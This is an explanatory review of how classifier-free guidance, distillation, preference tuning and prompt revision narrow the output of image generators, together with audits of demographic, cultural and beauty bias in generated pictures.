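Image generators usually use classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer blanks out the captions for a random portion of examples, so the same network learns to remove noise both with and without a prompt. During generation, the software runs the network both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference between the two results.

At each step, the network's output determines which way the unfinished picture $x$ should move. This movement is called the flow. If $v(x \mid c)$ is the flow for the prompt $c$ (the conditional flow) and $v(x)$ is the flow without a prompt (the unconditional flow), the guided flow is:

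$$v_w(x \mid c) = w\,v(x \mid c) + (1-w)\,v(x)$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength. A weight of 1 gives the plain conditional flow, and a weight of 3 gives three times the conditional flow minus twice the unconditional one. (Some papers number the scale differently, so that 0 means no guidance.)

A common approximation treats guidance as doing the same thing to the probabilities of finished pictures, with the weights as powers:

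$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)^{w}\, p(x)^{1-w}$$

Suppose that 70 per cent of a model's unguided pictures for a prompt show a common label and 30 per cent show a rare one, while pictures made without any prompt are split 50/50. With a guidance weight of 3, the common label gets $0.7^3 \times 0.5^{-2} = 1.372$ and the rare one gets $0.3^3 \times 0.5^{-2} = 0.108$. Dividing each by their total gives about 93 per cent and 7 per cent. The normalised entropy drops from 0.88 to 0.38, and the common label now counts as a default under Rassin and colleagues' 80 per cent standard.

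According to this approximation, guidance makes more common whatever distinguishes the prompt's pictures from pictures in general, which may not be the majority label. If 90 per cent of pictures made without a prompt also had the common label, the same calculation would cut its share from 70 per cent to 14 per cent. In practice, a label typical of a prompt is often distinctive too, like the white coat in a picture of a doctor, and guidance then makes it more common.

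### What guidance does to the distribution

The approximation is convenient but wrong, because the software applies guidance to noisy pictures at every step, and reweighting those doesn't give the same result as reweighting finished pictures and then adding noise. Researchers have known this since 2023. In November 2026, Pfrommer and colleagues derived an exact result for a simplified case in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*.

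They assume that the pictures for a prompt fall into several clusters, all equally far from a common centre, and that pictures made without a prompt form a single cloud around that centre. Their reason for treating the unprompted pictures so crudely is that real models draw much worse pictures without a prompt. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The guided flow is exactly the flow that would produce a stretched version of the clusters, with each one $w$ times as far from the centre and $\sqrt{w}$ times as wide.
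2. To produce that stretched version in full, the software would have to start from noise with $\sqrt{w}$ times the usual spread.
3. The software actually starts from ordinary noise, which lies closer to zero. The pictures that come from noise near zero are therefore over-represented.

The stretching magnifies features, which would explain why strongly guided pictures look exaggerated. The mismatch in the starting noise produces mode collapse, because it concentrates the samples around the picture that the model would make from no noise at all. Compared with the stretched clusters, the probability of a picture $x$ changes by this factor:

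$$W(x) = w^{n/2} \exp\Bigl(-\frac{w-1}{2w}\,\lVert z(x) \rVert^2\Bigr)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to the picture, measured relative to its usual spread, and $n$ is the number of values in the noise. The factor is largest when $z(x)$ is zero. The fraction $(w-1)/2w$ is 0 without guidance and one third at a weight of 3, and it never reaches one half. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that this factor can't squeeze the pictures into a region narrower than one of the original clusters.

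The exact result differs greatly from the approximation even in the simplest version of the 70/30 example, with two well-separated clusters along a single line. Without guidance, a picture lands in the smaller cluster when its starting noise is more than 0.52 standard deviations below zero, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Guidance with weight $w$ multiplies that cut-off by $\sqrt{w}$. At a weight of 3, the cut-off is 0.91 and 18 per cent of pictures land in the smaller cluster, compared with 7 per cent under the approximation. At a weight of 12, the exact share is about 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent under the approximation.

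So the approximation greatly overstates the loss in this case. However, the bound doesn't guarantee the smaller cluster any minimum share, and the cluster's share keeps falling as the weight rises. A group that starts out rare could still disappear from most sets of ten pictures.

The approximation can also fail to predict a collapse at all. If the foxes in a model's pictures face left half the time, both with the prompt and without it, the formula predicts an even split at any guidance weight. The exact result allows the pictures to collapse to one direction, the one the fox faces in the zero-noise picture.

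### Checks on FLUX and Stable Diffusion

Pfrommer and colleagues tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, and their own models, which draw a requested class of object. They made 10,000 pictures per prompt or class at each of several guidance weights up to 12, and grouped the pictures into clusters. As guidance increased, the clusters moved away from the centre in the directions the theory predicts, with no net movement in randomly chosen directions.

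The test of mode collapse used only FLUX. The researchers started with 54 prompts whose subject has two plausible versions, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They kept the 29 that produced both versions reasonably often without guidance. For each of these, they generated images from the same 512 starting noises at each of five guidance weights, and a vision-language model classified which version each image showed.

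Starting from true zero noise often gave damaged images, because the model had not been trained on such an input. To find the zero-noise picture, the researchers instead started from ordinary noise with its coarse structure removed, since that structure largely determines a picture's layout. They made a prediction only if all eight pictures generated this way clearly showed the same version.

In the five prompts the researchers highlight, which started close to an even split, the predicted version became more common as the guidance weight rose. The other version still appeared even at a weight of 12, as the theory suggests. These prompts had the largest increases, so the typical effect is probably smaller. The theory also assumes that pictures made with and without a prompt have the same spread around their centres, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiments support the theory's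 account of the direction of the collapse better than they support any particular percentage.

The effect on gender may often be smaller than in the 70/30 example. Seshadri and colleagues found little amplification after matching captions and prompts. They presumably used guidance, as is usual for Stable Diffusion. Roos and colleagues found that stronger guidance increased gender bias, but in a small model trained on a heavily skewed collection of faces.

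The effect of guidance also depends on its timing. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guidance early in the denoising process suppresses weaker modes, and that late guidance reduces the variation within each mode. In a set of fox images, early guidance would suppress foxes facing the less common way, and late guidance would make foxes facing the same way look more alike.

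### Why developers use guidance anyway

Developers accept the loss of variety because guidance makes individual pictures match the prompt more closely and look sharper and more coherent. Before guidance was introduced, diffusion models that drew requested classes did worse than the best generative adversarial networks.

Pfrommer and colleagues recount that the best guidance weight depends on what a developer measures. FID, which compares a whole set of pictures with real ones, is best at low weights. Inception Score, an older measure that mainly reflects the quality of individual pictures, keeps improving as the weight increases, although very high weights spoil the pictures by oversaturating their colours. A developer who judges pictures one at a time will therefore tend to choose a higher weight than one who looks at whole sets, and most users also judge pictures one at a time.

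Guidance might explain part of the gap between older and newer models in Rassin and colleagues' ranking. They ran every model at its default settings, which normally include a guidance weight, so the scores reflect those settings as well as what each model learned. The ranking doesn't show how much guidance contributed. Turning it down may not be enough to restore the variety, because developers often train fast models to imitate guided ones, and the fast models then inherit any skew that guidance introduced.

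## How faster sampling, preference tuning and prompt revision narrow the output

After training an image generator, a company can train a faster model to imitate it, tune that model on human ratings, and have a language model rewrite each prompt before the image model receives it. Each step has a practical purpose but can also make the images more alike.

### Distillation into few-step models

Distillation speeds up image generation by training a "student" model to do in a few steps what a "teacher" model does in dozens. Gandikota and Bau (2025) found in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* that SDXL took 9.22 seconds to make an image with 50 steps, while a distilled version took 0.64 seconds with four.

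The fast, distilled version of SDXL produced less varied pictures than the original. Gandikota and Bau made 100 pictures from each of five prompts and used DreamSim, a distance designed to reflect human judgements of similarity, to measure how different they looked. The average distance between two pictures fell from 0.337 for SDXL to 0.264 for the distilled version, and from 0.484 to 0.347 for pictures of a person.

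The training objective partly explains the narrowing. A popular method called distribution matching minimises $D(p_S \parallel p_T)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's distribution $p_S$ from the teacher's distribution $p_T$. Each picture counts in proportion to how often the student makes it, so a picture the student never makes adds nothing to the divergence. Training therefore penalises the student for making pictures that the teacher would rarely make, but doesn't directly penalise it for leaving out some of the teacher's pictures.

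*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, shows that when a student can reproduce only one of several separate clusters, the divergence is $-\log$ of that cluster's share. If 70 per cent of a teacher's foxes face left and 30 per cent face right, a student that can learn only one direction has a divergence of 0.51 bits if it always draws left-facing foxes and 1.74 bits if it always draws right-facing ones. Training would favour the left-facing foxes, and the others would disappear. A student that reproduced both shares exactly would score 0, so the objective leads to collapse only when the student falls short of a perfect copy, as it usually will with four steps instead of 50.

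Distilled models lose variety mostly in their first sampling step. Gandikota and Bau calculated the final image a model would produce if it continued in its current direction from a given step. The distilled models had largely settled the composition after one step, whereas the original model needed about 30 per cent of its steps.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*. They used 100 prompts with ten seeds each and measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings. The teacher scored 0.269 and its four-step student 0.214. They then replaced the student's first step with the teacher's steps over the same interval and left the other three unchanged, which raised the score to 0.312. Diversity increased for 98 of the 100 prompts. The later steps can evidently preserve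 differences between seeds, but the student's first step has already removed many of them.

Oddly, the mixture scored higher than the teacher. Gandikota and Bau found the same with their own mixture, which averaged 0.350. Their mixture was most varied when the borrowed first step used almost no guidance, so some of the gain may come from removing guidance where it matters most, as well as from undoing the effect of distillation.

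Distillation doesn't always reduce variety. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, compared five students with their teachers by asking how often at least one of $k$ pictures satisfies the prompt. If a single picture succeeds with probability $q$, the answer is:

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

The researchers average this over many prompts. A student that always succeeds on one prompt and never on another scores 50 per cent however many pictures it makes. A teacher that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on both scores 20 per cent with one picture but 89 per cent with ten.

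On four benchmarks, every distilled student model beat its teacher when each model made one picture per prompt. As the number of pictures rose towards 256, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. A developer who tests only one picture per prompt would therefore see distillation as an improvement.

The four exceptions all involved LCM-SDXL, a student that learns to follow the teacher's denoising path in fewer steps and doesn't use distribution matching. This fits Rassin and colleagues' ranking, in which SDXL and its LCM version were almost equally varied and SDXL-Turbo, made with another method, scored well below both.

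These students also differ in their teachers and training data, so Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step design each time and changed only the training objective. With a distribution-matching method, the pictures for each prompt grew more alike late in training, even at the weakest guidance setting, and stronger guidance increased this loss of variety. With a path-following method, variety stayed nearly constant. This is good evidence that the objective affects variety separately from guidance. Wang and colleagues report that several recent large models use the distribution-matching method.

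Current fast models still give users little variety. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling*, made sets of four pictures with the four-step FLUX.2 [klein] 4B and found an average Vendi Score (the effective number of distinct pictures) of 1.7. SDXL-Turbo scored 1.9, close to the 2.0 that Harrington and colleagues measured. Neither study compared these models with their teachers, so the scores don't show how much of the sameness comes from distillation.

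### Tuning on human ratings

A model that imitates web pictures also imitates the dull and clumsy ones, so developers tune it towards pictures that people like. They collect human ratings of generated pictures and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the image model to raise the average predicted rating of its pictures.

Maximising the average rating favours a safe style. Suppose everyone rates a glossy portrait 7 out of 10, while a watercolour, a pencil sketch and a grainy photograph each get 9 from a different third of the raters and 5 from everyone else. Those three styles average 6.3, so a model that maximises the average rating will make only glossy portraits. A set with one picture in each of the other three styles would have included a picture that each rater scored 9.

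Even if all the raters agreed, maximising the rating would push the model towards the single highest-scoring kind of picture. Developers can limit this with a penalty for drifting from the original model $p_0$:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, D(p \parallel p_0)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the predicted rating of a picture and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, the distribution that maximises $J$ is:

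$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose 30 per cent of the original model's portraits are glossy and these score one point higher than the rest. With $\beta = 1$, the best mix is 54 per cent glossy. With $\beta = 0.25$ it is 96 per cent, and with no penalty it is 100 per cent. The penalty therefore limits the shift towards glossy portraits but doesn't prevent it.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise a predicted aesthetic score. Two existing methods, used without a penalty, reached high scores, but the pictures became much less varied and matched their prompts less well.

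Penalties have drawbacks too. *GARDO* (2025) points out that the original model is usually flawed, so keeping the tuned model close to it slows learning. In an experiment in *iADD* (2026), a penalty made the model exploit the reward less, but a method without a penalty balanced reward and diversity better.

The penalty also uses the same direction of divergence as distillation, so it stays limited even when a model drops a style completely. Developers can vary its strength during denoising. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of tuning methods, describes using a stronger penalty in the early steps, which determine the layout, and a weaker one later.

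In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much preference tuning reduces variety in generated images. They tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using the reward model HPS-v2.1, and tested the results on 3,200 prompts. A quarter of the prompts asked for different kinds of faces, and the other three quarters varied artistic style, layout, and photographic qualities such as brightness, with one quarter for each.

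The researchers also proposed a remedy. They noticed that the reward model scored an oily, over-rendered picture highly even though the prompt asked for minimalism. Adding "realistic" to the prompt when scoring a glossy picture lowered the rating. They therefore trained a general correction of this kind, applied it inside the reward model, and tuned the image model on the corrected ratings.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Predicted rating | Sameness of faces (lower is more varied) | Range of styles | Spread of layouts | Photographic variety |
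|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Tuned on corrected ratings | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The Flow-GRPO version had the highest predicted rating but was the least varied on all four measures, and its range of styles fell by three-quarters. The version tuned on corrected ratings was more varied than the original on every measure and also had a higher predicted rating. Chen and colleagues designed both the remedy and the benchmark, so other researchers need to confirm the remedy's advantage.

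These prompts named the style or lighting they wanted, so the test differs from running one vague prompt many times. Users can often escape an ordinary default by asking for something else. The damage here is in one way worse, because the tuned models kept the same look when the prompt asked for a black-and-white picture. The score on an independent test of prompt-following also fell, from 0.663 before tuning to 0.517 with Flow-GRPO. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt made the losses smaller, but the score for range of styles still fell to 0.133.

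### Prompt revision

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. One likely reason is that developers train image models on long, detailed captions, while users type only a few words. Revision can also include translation. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, an audit by Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), found that DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 turned every prompt into English.

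Revision can add variety. When the researchers asked DALL-E 3 for "a family", the revised prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father, and a Black, a South Asian and a Middle Eastern child. It can also close off possibilities. Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. (Some developers add demographic variety deliberately.)

The audit used a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW, which covers 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas of life, from housing to policing. Each subject has a baseline prompt in English that names no place, and 31 others that name a place and use a language people speak there, such as the Italian for "a living room in Italy". The 31 combinations of place and language cover 15 languages and bring the total to $280 + 280 \times 31 = 8{,}960$ prompts.

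The researchers sent every prompt to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. They analysed one revised prompt and one picture for each accepted prompt. DALL-E 3 refused 152 prompts, mostly about politics, GPT Image 1.5 refused 105, and Imagen 4 refused none.

### Marking, flattening and stereotypes

The first measure, marking, is how far naming a place moves the revised prompt away from the baseline. The researchers converted both texts into embeddings and calculated:

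$$\mathrm{CMS} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{baseline}}, e_{\text{place}})$$

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts about Finland in DALL-E 3 had the highest, at 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were also near the top. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Finland. But the ranking suggests that a prompt that names no place gets something close to an American scene.

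Flattening occurs when revision adds the same few words whatever the subject. The score averages two shares:

$$\mathrm{CFS} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 18 per cent of the vocabulary is distinctive and 90 per cent of prompts gain one of the ten words, the score is 0.54.

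Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the highest flattening scores, although the paper's abstract emphasises non-Western places. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48, and Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5. In these places, at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. Some Arabic-speaking places had heavy marking but only moderate flattening, so the two are separate problems.

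To look for stereotypes, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place. Finland's included snow, pine and birch, though many of the prompts were about subjects such as advertising or politics. Egypt's included pyramids and sphinxes, and Mexico's included sombreros and mariachi bands. When someone asked DALL-E 3 for an opposition politician in Australia, the revised prompt added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. The researchers relied on their own judgement for this part of the audit, and they note that people from these places might see the words differently.

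### Testing whether revision is the cause

An image model might draw pyramids for Egypt even when the prompt hasn't been revised. To separate the effect of revision from the model's own defaults, Urman and colleagues ran the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's revised versions on SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, which they could use without a revision step. They kept all other settings the same. The test covered English prompts about Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 270 pairs for each country. A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

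Certain words became much more common with the revised prompts. These are some of the changes for FLUX.2-dev:

| Place | Word in the descriptions | Original prompts (%) | Revised prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | jack (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 39.8 |
| United Kingdom | decker (as in double-decker) | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Australia | desert | 0.0 | 14.3 |
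| India | kurta | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| United States | suburban | 1.8 | 12.9 |

Only the prompt changed within each pair, so revision must have caused these differences. Across the four places, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common with each image model, and only one or two became rarer. India was a partial exception because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, though revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

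The researchers also report that revision increased marking and flattening in the pictures. Marking rose significantly in every case except India on SDXL Lightning. The typical rise on FLUX.2-dev was largest for the United States, which suggests that adding detail of any kind moves a picture away from the baseline. The word counts are therefore better evidence of stereotyping. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX.2-dev. Some individual scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so they appear to be sums and shouldn't be compared with the scores for the revised prompts.

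A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of revision from that of the prompt's language, and revision again added words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen". All the revised prompts in these tests came from one small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers had selected for GPT Image 1.5. The tests show that revision can cause stereotyped pictures, but not how much it contributes to them in DALL-E 3 or Imagen 4.

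The audit also doesn't measure what happens when someone runs one prompt repeatedly. Revision could make the pictures more varied than those from the image model alone if the language model writes a different scene each time. But if it always writes the beach at sunset, then whatever the seed, the pictures will all show the couple there.

### What users can see or switch off

Prompt revision is the easiest of these causes to expose, but most users still can't see it. Urman and colleagues say in a September 2026 paper that end users typically can't switch it off, and that companies provide the revised prompts through their APIs (interfaces for programmers) but not on their websites. GPT Image 1.5's API also let the researchers choose which language model revised the prompts. With DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, they could read the revised prompts but not control the revision. Around March 2026, xAI's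 API stopped returning revised prompts, although the system still made them.

Nobody can switch off distillation or preference tuning in a finished model, because both have changed the network itself. A user can only choose another model, which requires knowing how the developer made each one. Open models give more choice, such as using the original 50-step Qwen-Image instead of the faster Qwen-Image-Lightning. People who run an open model themselves can also send it exactly the prompt they typed and, on many models, lower the guidance weight. They can't remove the effects of the training captions without retraining.

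Showing people the revised prompt would help only partly, because a snowy street is a reasonable setting for one Finnish lawyer. People would recognize it as a default only if they had also seen snow in revised prompts about advertising and family life.

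## Who is missing from generated images, and what harm has been shown

Defaults matter most when they determine which people appear in a picture and how those people look. Audits of generated people report four findings, which discussions of bias often merge:

- Under-representation: a group has a smaller share of the pictures than of some reference population.
- Stereotyping: the pictures tie a group to particular jobs, traits or styles.
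- Sameness within a group: pictures of the group look more alike than its members do.
- Idealised looks: generated people are more attractive than real ones.

A generator can have any of these faults without the others. It could draw as many Nigerian lawyers as German ones and still dress all the Nigerians alike or make everyone look like a fashion model. A developer who adds more Nigerians to the images changes only how often each nationality appears.

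### The early audits

The first large audits tested models from 2022. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to make 100 faces for each of ten occupations. A classifier labelled 99 per cent of the generated software developers white, while 56 per cent of software developers in the United States are white. The faces generated for "a terrorist" also followed a stereotype, with brown skin, dark hair and beards.

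In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues made 2,040 pictures from prompts covering 68 combinations of gender and ethnicity, and sorted them into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then checked which clusters the pictures for 146 occupations resembled, so that they didn't have to assign a race or gender to people who don't exist. Black people hold 22 per cent of US jobs in the fifth of occupations where their share is largest, but only 4.5 per cent of DALL-E 2's pictures for those occupations fell into clusters associated with Black people.

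In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Basu, Babu and Pruthi asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated pictures of everyday things, such as a house or a wedding, matched their surroundings. When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39 out of 5. The United States scored highest, at 3.35, followed by India at 3.24, and Greece scored lowest, at 1.94. Scores rose with a country's population but not with its income per head, so they don't fit the simple explanation that rich countries crowd out poor ones. However, more than half of the countries were in Europe and only one was in Africa, so the ratings reveal little about the poorest places.

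### Who appears when the prompt is "a person"

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also known as Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each system, producing 3,200 pictures. The face-analysis program DeepFace then estimated the gender, race and age of the people shown.

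DeepFace labelled 95.9 per cent of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9 per cent of those in GPT's as white. It labelled none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images as Black or Asian. In GPT's images, it labelled 38 people as Black and six as Asian. At those rates, about two-thirds of ten-picture sets from Gemini and nearly three-quarters of those from GPT would show only white people.

Balestri also measured skin colour, after correcting for the lighting. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), about nine in ten of GPT's pictures were type I or II, which supports the race labels. Gemini's results are less clear. Of its pictures of "a person", 71 per cent were type III or IV, and about 30 of its pictures overall were type V or VI, even though DeepFace labelled nobody Black. Make-up may have darkened some readings, and classifiers make mistakes, so the label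 "white" seems to cover a wide range of faces here.

The same pictures show how alike the people within a group can be. When given the prompt "a person", Gemini generated people who were 99 per cent women and whose skin tones had a standard deviation of only 0.61 on the ten-step Monk scale, compared with 1.68 for "an individual".

The two systems had opposite gender defaults:

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 (%) | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (%) |
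|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

Women made up 93.7 per cent of the people in Gemini's images and 29.4 per cent of those in GPT's. Pooling the results gives 61.5 per cent women, which could make the imbalance seem mild.

### Do the defaults mirror the data?

The two systems have opposite gender defaults, so they cannot both be mirroring the same world. This rules out the simplest version of a common explanation for defaults, that models mirror their data. A system that mirrored the human population would draw men about half the time, and two systems that had copied the same stock of web photographs should at least lean toward the same gender.

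Each system could still mirror its own training data, but outsiders can't check because Google and OpenAI don't publish that data. Pictures captioned with one word may also differ from those captioned with its synonym. GPT Image 1.5 drew men almost every time for "a human being" but only about a quarter of the time for "someone", so it is too simple to say that its default person is a man. Perhaps captions containing "human being" tend to accompany pictures of men, much as "president" refers to different people in captions and in prompts.

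Prompt revision could also cause the reversal. If a language model rewrites "someone" as a young woman by a window, the image model's own default for "someone" hardly matters. Balestri kept the systems' default settings and didn't report any revised prompts, so the results can't separate the effect of prompt revision from the image model's own default.

Balestri suggests that Google may have tried to counteract male bias in its data and overshot, while OpenAI's system stayed closer to uncurated web data. The experiment doesn't test this, and a broad effort to diversify Gemini's output should have produced more than 4 per cent non-white people. Tuning on human ratings is another possible cause, since raters may prefer pictures of young women.

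Other results also suggest that defaults depend on how a company builds its system. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five older models by generating 21,140 pictures of people in 151 occupations. When the prompts were in German instead of English, the share of white faces in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's pictures rose from 68 to 97 per cent. With English prompts, DALL-E 3 had the lowest share of white faces, at 43 per cent. Balestri found 97 per cent for GPT Image 1.5, a later OpenAI system, but those prompts didn't name occupations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

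There is little evidence on whether newer systems have a better gender balance. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared GPT-image-1 with four versions of Stable Diffusion on five occupations. Men made up about 69 per cent of the people in GPT-image-1's pictures and 84.5 per cent of those in Stable Diffusion's. But there were only 20 GPT-image-1 pictures per occupation, so its figure for each occupation has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

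### Stereotypes that survive a direct request

*IMPLICIT-Bench* measures stereotyping with groups of three prompts. One leaves an attribute open, one specifies the stereotype, and one specifies its opposite. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man every time when the researchers changed the prompt to "a woman mover".

Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52 per cent of pictures from the neutral prompts and the opposite in 5 per cent. These figures are not typical of ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes in which its pictures leaned towards the stereotype. One of the two models that scored the pictures rated about a third of all the candidate scenes as leaning that way.

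The selection matters less for the comparison between requests. In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97 per cent of requests for the stereotype and 54 per cent of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31 per cent of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. Naming the desired attribute is therefore least reliable when that attribute differs from what the model draws by default.

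The high bias score reported earlier for GPT Image 2 came from these same scenes, although neither that model nor Nano Banana 2 was used to choose them. In one scene, a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, every model tested drew a white couple. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 per cent of the neutral prompts, mostly ones about race, religion and professions, and users may find such refusals as unhelpful as stereotypes.

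### Products for women, products for men

In Choi and colleagues' product pictures, naming a group changed more than the colour of the cars. When no group was named, GPT Image-1's teddy bears were mostly tan, but all 20 of its bears "for Black people" were chocolate brown. Its cars changed from sedans to hatchbacks for young adults. Two models responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups.

The researchers emphasise that all 20 pictures shared the same label in 852 cases, or 26.6 per cent of the total, which appears to cover every combination of model, product, prompt and attribute. Because that includes plain prompts and attributes such as whether the product has text on it, many of these cases may be uniform without being stereotyped. A stricter count includes only cases where at least 70 per cent of the pictures from the plain prompt shared one label and at least 70 per cent shared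 a different label once the prompt named a group. There were 109 of these, just under 4 per cent of the possible cases.

Choi and colleagues also compared the plain products with those for each group. On average, the plain products were most like those for middle-aged and white people, and least like those for elderly people and women. So an image of a product, such as a laptop, can be skewed towards some groups of customers even when it shows no people.

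The pattern also appears in at least one newer system, Nano Banana 2. When the researchers tested cars and laptops on it, the plain laptops were silver and all 20 laptops for women were rose gold. They didn't compare any of these results with what people buy. Some differences may reflect real preferences, but preferences are unlikely to explain why every laptop for women was rose gold.

### Idealised faces

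Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Most of their prompts combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with a sex and one of eight occupations, as in "a Nigerian female lawyer". None of the prompts mentioned attractiveness. They compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three automated measures of attractiveness.

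On average, the generated faces scored 1.23, 0.94 and 0.43 standard deviations above the photographs on the three measures. On the main measure, the gap was nearly two standard deviations when the photographs came from one collection of standard portraits, but almost zero when they came from a collection built for research on beauty.

Human ratings give firmer evidence, because the automated scores correlated only moderately with them (0.48 to 0.61). The researchers asked 550 US adults to rate 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7. Photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored significantly higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. These are the results for some of the generators, along with the racial gaps on the main automated measure:

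| Generator | Human rating above photographs (points) | White–Black gap, automated | White–Nigerian gap, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Midjourney v8 | 1.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Image | 1.38 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

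The automated measures alone would have misleadingly suggested progress. They showed Midjourney's gap with photographs shrinking from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, while human ratings showed it growing from 0.97 points to 1.62.

The researchers couldn't determine the cause. Preference tuning may contribute, since it rewards pictures that people like, but Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022 before such tuning was common, already scored 1.57 standard deviations above the photographs on the main measure. Developers also filter training pictures by aesthetic score, which could have a similar effect.

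Although idealised, the generated faces varied more in attractiveness than the photographs did, with 1.5 to 2.8 times the variance on the two measures built to rate attractiveness. Some of the extra variance probably comes from pooling 27 different systems.

### The ordering by race

Every group in this audit had the same number of fully specified prompts, so under-representation can't explain differences in how the groups looked. Of the three automated measures of attractiveness, one ranked white faces first and another ranked Korean faces first, but all three ranked the faces for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian prompts in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last. On the two main measures, white faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces for every generator.

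The measures themselves might be biased against Black faces, so Alvero and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they applied the same measures to photographs of real people. On the main measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 points in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. On the other two measures, it rose from 0.38 to 0.74 and from 0.03 to 0.17.

They then compared how far each group's generated faces exceeded photographs of the same group:

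$$(G_W - P_W) - (G_B - P_B)$$

Here $G$ is the average score of generated faces, $P$ is the average score of photographs, and the subscripts stand for white and Black. If a measure always deducted 0.3 points from Black faces, the deduction would lower both $G_B$ and $P_B$ and cancel out. The difference was 0.73, 0.69 and about 0.45 standard deviations on the three measures, so generators appear to beautify white people more than Black people.

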